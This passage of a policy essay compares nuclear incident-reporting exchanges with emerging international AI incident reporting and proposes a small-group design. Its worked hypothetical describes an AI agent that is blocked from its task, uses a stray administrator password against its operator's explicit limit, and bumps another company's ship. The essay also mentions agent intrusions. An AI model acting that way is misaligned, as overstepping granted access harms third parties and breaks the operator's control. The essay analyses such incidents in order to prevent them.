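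The closest thing to a measured effect in their paper comes from cybersecurity. Kesari (2023) found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed this loophole. These results support compulsory reporting with precise definitions, but they concern reports to a domestic enforcer. Companies may have improved their security because they feared the attorney general, without learning anything from each other's breaches.

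A similar study of the IRS would be difficult. Serious reactor accidents are rare, and most countries with reactors belong to the exchange, which leaves few non-members for comparison. The exchange also began at about the same time as other reforms that followed Three Mile Island, including INPO and the inspectors stationed at American plants, so its effects are hard to separate from theirs.

Another problem is that Wei and Heim only kept industries whose reporting systems were public, well documented, open to at least two kinds of reporter and not mainly for emergencies. This is a reasonable way to learn how established systems work, but it cannot show how often attempts to build them fail. A feature shared by all the systems studied might have been just as common among those that failed. The 13 industries they dropped include defence, weapons and biosecurity, where secrecy probably causes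 the problems most like those of an exchange between rival states. The six nuclear systems they studied also do not include the operators' own confidential channels, INPO and WANO.

The rail programme is one of the most informative cases in the paper because it had the same operator as the aviation system and a similar design, yet about 97% of railroad companies did not take part. Copying the rules of a successful exchange would not be enough to make AI developers use an incident database.

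## Which nuclear features could transfer: evidence from the first international attempts

In autumn 2026 governments made their first attempts to tell each other about AI incidents. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and Singapore proposed a pilot in which countries would learn from failures elsewhere. Nuclear authorities use separate systems for warning and for learning.

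### Alerts and lessons

On 28 April 1986, workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, found radioactive contamination that had drifted from Chernobyl, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government had not warned its neighbours. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

The Convention is a binding treaty for emergencies. It applies when an accident has released, or will probably release, radioactive material that could affect safety in another country. The state where the accident happens must then notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. It gives the time, exact place and nature of the accident, then what it knows about the cause, the weather and the likely course of the release. Each state also names a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

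The IRS would not have helped in the week after Chernobyl, when officials had to decide whether children could drink the local milk. The Convention would not have helped with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse or the clogged strainers at Barsebäck, because neither event threatened another country with radiation. An alert has to arrive within hours, even if the cause is still unknown, while a report written so that others can learn from an event can take weeks but is much less useful if it doesn't give the cause.

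An AI alert would tell the recipient which systems an agent has reached, how to recognise and block it, and whether anyone has stopped it. A duty to send such alerts would be harder to enforce than its nuclear equivalent. Swedish instruments detected the Chernobyl fallout without Soviet help, and the wind showed roughly where it came from. Hugging Face detected its intruder but could not tell whose agent it was, so a government that failed to report a similar incident might never be identified.

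### The channel between Washington and Beijing

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the American proposal on 20 September after talks with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. It was for a "notification mechanism" covering AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a channel later that week in Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), so the channel rests on statements the two governments published afterwards.

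Those two statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match. The White House promised a channel for "SI incidents", and China's State Council promised one for "AI incidents". The difference may be only in the labels, but if American officials came to read "SI" as meaning only the most advanced models, the two sides would have different ideas of when to use the channel.

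By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but a news aggregator is weak evidence for an agreement between governments. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported the same day that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

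The lack of a threshold is a serious gap. Suppose the agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal had entered a Chinese statistics portal instead. Access to a government system sounds like a national security matter, but the files might have been harmless. An American official could defend either calling or not calling, and not calling would be easier. The 20 visa applications would almost certainly not have qualified for a call.

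In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, for example, Chinese analysts would see an intrusion from American servers. A prompt call explaining what had happened might stop China from retaliating. But a government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation, so the caller would need to send something the other side could check, such as a list of the agent's actions to compare with the power company's own logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and logs of what an agent did on the victim's own computers would fit that description.

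Who would receive an alert also matters. The United States and China held their first AI dialogue of the Trump administration within their economic and trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). If the channel stays there, an alert from an American laboratory might have to go from the Pentagon official who is working out domestic reporting to the Treasury before reaching Beijing. A tariff dispute could also interrupt the channel. A contact point outside the trade talks, staffed by people who can read a security log, would be safer.

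The channel is for alerts only, but the two sides could eventually use the accompanying dialogue to share lessons. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention this. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), China's foreign ministry says it wants to keep talking to Washington but regards the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

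### Singapore's pilot

On 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international AI incident-reporting pilot at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland. The European Commission and 22 countries took part, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). In September, many of the same governments had signed a declaration on keeping frontier AI under human control. It included a request that governments share reports of serious safety incidents.

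Wong's pilot would be a learning exercise. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what to record about each. They would then look for a secure way to collect and exchange reports, find out what goes wrong in practice, and only afterwards consider a wider system. Taking part would be voluntary, and EconoTimes reports that Wong wants any exchange to respect legitimate security and commercial concerns. Norway and Finland promised further expert talks but did not say the pilot would go ahead.

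The most original part of the proposal is that users would report incidents. Wong observed that most of what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also encounter failures and near misses. Many of these do not meet any existing reporting threshold. A nuclear exchange never needed reports from users, because only the company that runs a reactor uses it.

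Users' reports would fill a gap, but they would lack depth. Australia, for example, held little of what another developer would need to know about the Medicare intrusion. The American channel would instead collect what the developer's government knows, since Bessent described each government giving notice of incidents involving its own models. A useful report needs both this information and what victims and users saw.

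Singapore's diplomats are probably right that incident reporting is a good subject for a first agreement. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that Tan Kiat How, a minister in Singapore's digital ministry, named it among the areas where countries with different AI rules can agree. Countries that disagree about how strictly to regulate a model can still want to know if it has started using other people's passwords.

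### The OECD's common form

The pilot could take its categories from the OECD's common reporting framework, which has 29 criteria, and Wong wants to build on existing work. The framework draws on the OECD's earlier scheme for classifying AI systems, which covers the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model and the task. According to dig.watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann has described coordinated transparency and incident reporting as the most critical safety infrastructure to develop for frontier AI.

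The OECD designed the form for AI incidents of every kind, from a biased hiring tool to a driverless car crash. Reports about agents would need a supplement covering permissions, test runs and the reliability of the records. A form is also the easiest part of an exchange. This one suits learning rather than alerts, because responders should not have to work through 29 criteria while an agent is still inside a hospital's network.

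### Feature by feature

The table below gives a verdict on nine features of the nuclear exchange, each judged by the condition that makes it work.

| Nuclear feature | What it depends on | Does AI meet the condition? | Possible substitute | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common report form | Members describe events in the same terms | Partly | The OECD's criteria with a supplement for agents | Transfers with changes |
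| Fixed deadlines | Somebody notices the event, and the lesson stays useful for months | Often not | A short notice within days, a full report within a month, and updates for new models | Transfers with changes |
| Near-miss criteria | A written statement of what should have happened | Only where operators record an agent's limits | The limits that the operator sets before each task | Transfers with changes |
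| National coordinators | A government can give one office the job | Yes, though few have done so | None needed | Transfers as it is |
| Graded access | Readers keep secrets, and a leak does limited damage | Only for some of the information | A summary for all members and a separate technical annex | Transfers with changes |
| Observer status | Some states have nothing to report | No | Full membership for states that only use AI | Does not transfer |
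| Follow-up questions | Somebody can obtain an answer | Yes, if the developer cooperates | None needed | Transfers as it is |
| Annual expert meetings | The subject changes slowly | No | Online meetings every month or two | Transfers with changes |
| Licence-backed enforcement | A named operator needs the state's permission to run | No | A reporting law with powers to inspect and to order repairs | Does not transfer |

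An AI exchange can do without observer status, because full membership is a better arrangement for it. The loss of enforcement matters far more. Nuclear coordinators can rely on a voluntary exchange because plant operators must already report domestically, whereas the AI laws now in force require reporting only for very serious harm.

The nuclear exchange in effect admits only countries with a working national system. The same rule would leave an AI exchange nearly empty because, as the World Internet Conference found, few countries have stable reporting arrangements. It makes more sense to let countries join first and give them a deadline, perhaps two years later, to pass a reporting law. Some would miss it, but by then their coordinators would have a list of incidents that companies had refused to explain, which is good evidence to put before a legislature.

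The near-miss criteria need the most rewriting. Reactor designers can compare an event with decades of safety analysis, whereas a company that gives an agent a task may have written only two sentences about what the agent must not do. Those would still be enough to start with. If the operator wrote "use only the booking account" and the agent used another one, that is reportable even if nobody was harmed. Without written limits, nobody can say whether the agent broke a rule, and the lesson for other companies is to write their limits down.

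### A design for a small group

A hypothetical exchange might have six members: Singapore, Norway, Finland, Australia, Japan and the United States. These include the hosts of the October meeting, a country that has already suffered an intrusion and, most importantly, the home country of several frontier developers. The United States would be the hardest to recruit, since Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, but it is also the only member the group could not do without.

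Wong suggested that smaller groups from different regions take the lead in developing practical tools. A small group has fewer passwords that could be stolen and can change its rules quickly. However, it will miss incidents outside its membership, so it should accept new members once its rules have worked in a few real cases.

It could work under five rules:

- Each country appoints a coordinator, with a telephone that somebody always answers for alerts and a few technical staff for reports.
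- Either the home state or the affected state may open an entry, within 72 hours of learning about an incident.
- The home state completes the entry within 30 days, or writes down what is missing and why.
- Every entry has a summary that coordinators can pass to any company in their country, and a technical annex for named specialists.
- The entry stays open, and the developer repeats the test on each new model.

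In an imaginary incident, a Norwegian shipping company asks an AI agent to get an earlier berth in Singapore for a delayed ship. The agent runs on an American developer's model, and the shipping company has told it to use only the company's own booking account. The port's system rejects the request. The agent then finds an old administrator password in a shared document, logs in and moves another company's ship to a later slot. That ship waits six hours, and nobody is hurt.

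| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| First hours | The port notices the change and traces the login to the shipping company. Singapore's coordinator calls Norway's, and the company stops the agent. |
| Day 2 | Singapore opens an entry with the date, the system affected and what the agent changed. |
| Day 4 | Norway adds the agent's instructions and permissions and names the model. The American coordinator contacts the developer. |
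| Day 14 | The developer recreates the situation and runs it 500 times. The agent uses the old password in 15 runs. |
| Day 20 | The developer adds an instruction never to use a password found along the way. The agent now does so in 1 run out of 500. |
| Day 30 | The United States completes the entry, and all six coordinators send out the summary. |

The alert did its work in the first few hours, before anybody understood the cause. Everything after that is for other people's benefit. The summary would say that an agent blocked from finishing a task used a password it had come across, in 3% of runs, and that a clearer instruction nearly stopped it. Another developer can then work out how many runs it needs. If its own model misbehaves equally often, the chance of missing the behaviour in 100 runs is small:

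0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

The developer should not treat the repair as finished. One failure in 500 runs suggests a failure rate of 0.2%, but with so few failures the true rate could be several times higher. Thousands of companies may also be using the same model.

The annex would hold the agent's full transcript, details of how it got into the booking system and anything the developer disclosed about its training. The company that makes the booking software should get the relevant part at once, so it can stop the system from accepting old passwords. Most other readers would not need the annex.

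### Where the design could still fail

The port might not notice an agent that only read its competitors' bookings. Somebody complained in this case because a ship was late, but reading bookings would have prompted no complaint. The design's only remedy is to ask developers to search their old transcripts once one case is found.

The risk of a lawsuit could also make reports less complete. The owner of the delayed ship may sue, and the shipping company's lawyers will tell it to say as little as possible to the Norwegian coordinator. Unless Norwegian law protects the report from use in court, the entry could omit the instructions and permissions, which the developer needs to recreate the situation.

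The American part of the entry is the weakest. The incident did too little harm for the state laws to apply, so the developer could probably refuse to help. The other members would then see an empty field and could ask about it in public. That might embarrass a company that cares about its reputation in Singapore, but a company could still refuse to answer.

The design works better here if the model is open-weight. Suppose the shipping company had been running a Chinese open-weight model, and China did not belong to the group. Norwegian or Singaporean researchers could download the same model and run the test 500 times without asking permission. They would learn how often it fails and which instruction helps, but not what in the training caused the behaviour. The group would still get a better report than if the model came from an American developer that refused to cooperate.

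Finally, the recipients might ignore the summary. Unlike a nuclear plant, a Japanese company that runs agents has no inspector to ask what it did with a foreign report. The coordinators could ask developers to reply to each summary with the number of runs they tried and the result. These replies would take little effort to write and would at least show which developers had not looked.

### Developers alone, or everybody

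The American developer could tell its competitors directly, without going through governments. This would be faster, since engineers could exchange transcripts the same afternoon, and fewer people would see the sensitive parts. Most of the known intrusions of 2026 were failures inside a laboratory's own tests, and other developers might learn nearly as much about these from direct sharing as from a government database. Governments would mainly add a check on whether companies were really sharing their incidents.

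But the developer in this example heard about the incident only because a port and a shipping company told their governments. Neither the port nor the shipping company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and the Forum's agreement does not obviously cover a misused password at a port. Developers cannot share incidents they have not heard about, so Wong's point about users is the strongest reason for governments to be involved.

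The alternative to a restricted database is to publish everything, an option that discussions of such databases usually undervalue. On 16 September, according to AsiaOne, OpenAI announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour in its models, and published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Anybody could act on the reports the same day, including developers in China, countries that a small sharing group would leave out, and people running open-weight models at home. Nobody had to negotiate access, and there was no database to steal. The weakness is that OpenAI decides what to publish.

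Most of the summary in the port example could be public too. A criminal would learn little from it, because people already know that old passwords are dangerous. If members published summaries unless they had a specific reason not to, the restricted part would shrink to the annexes and a few sensitive cases and be easier to guard.

The argument against publishing incident summaries is that companies will say less if they know the public will read them. The NEA and IAEA believe this about nuclear operators, but nobody has measured it. Coordinators of Singapore's pilot could measure it among AI companies by publishing the summaries from a randomly chosen half of the participants, who would be told in advance, and keeping the other half's summaries restricted. They could then compare how many incidents each group reports and how much detail it gives.
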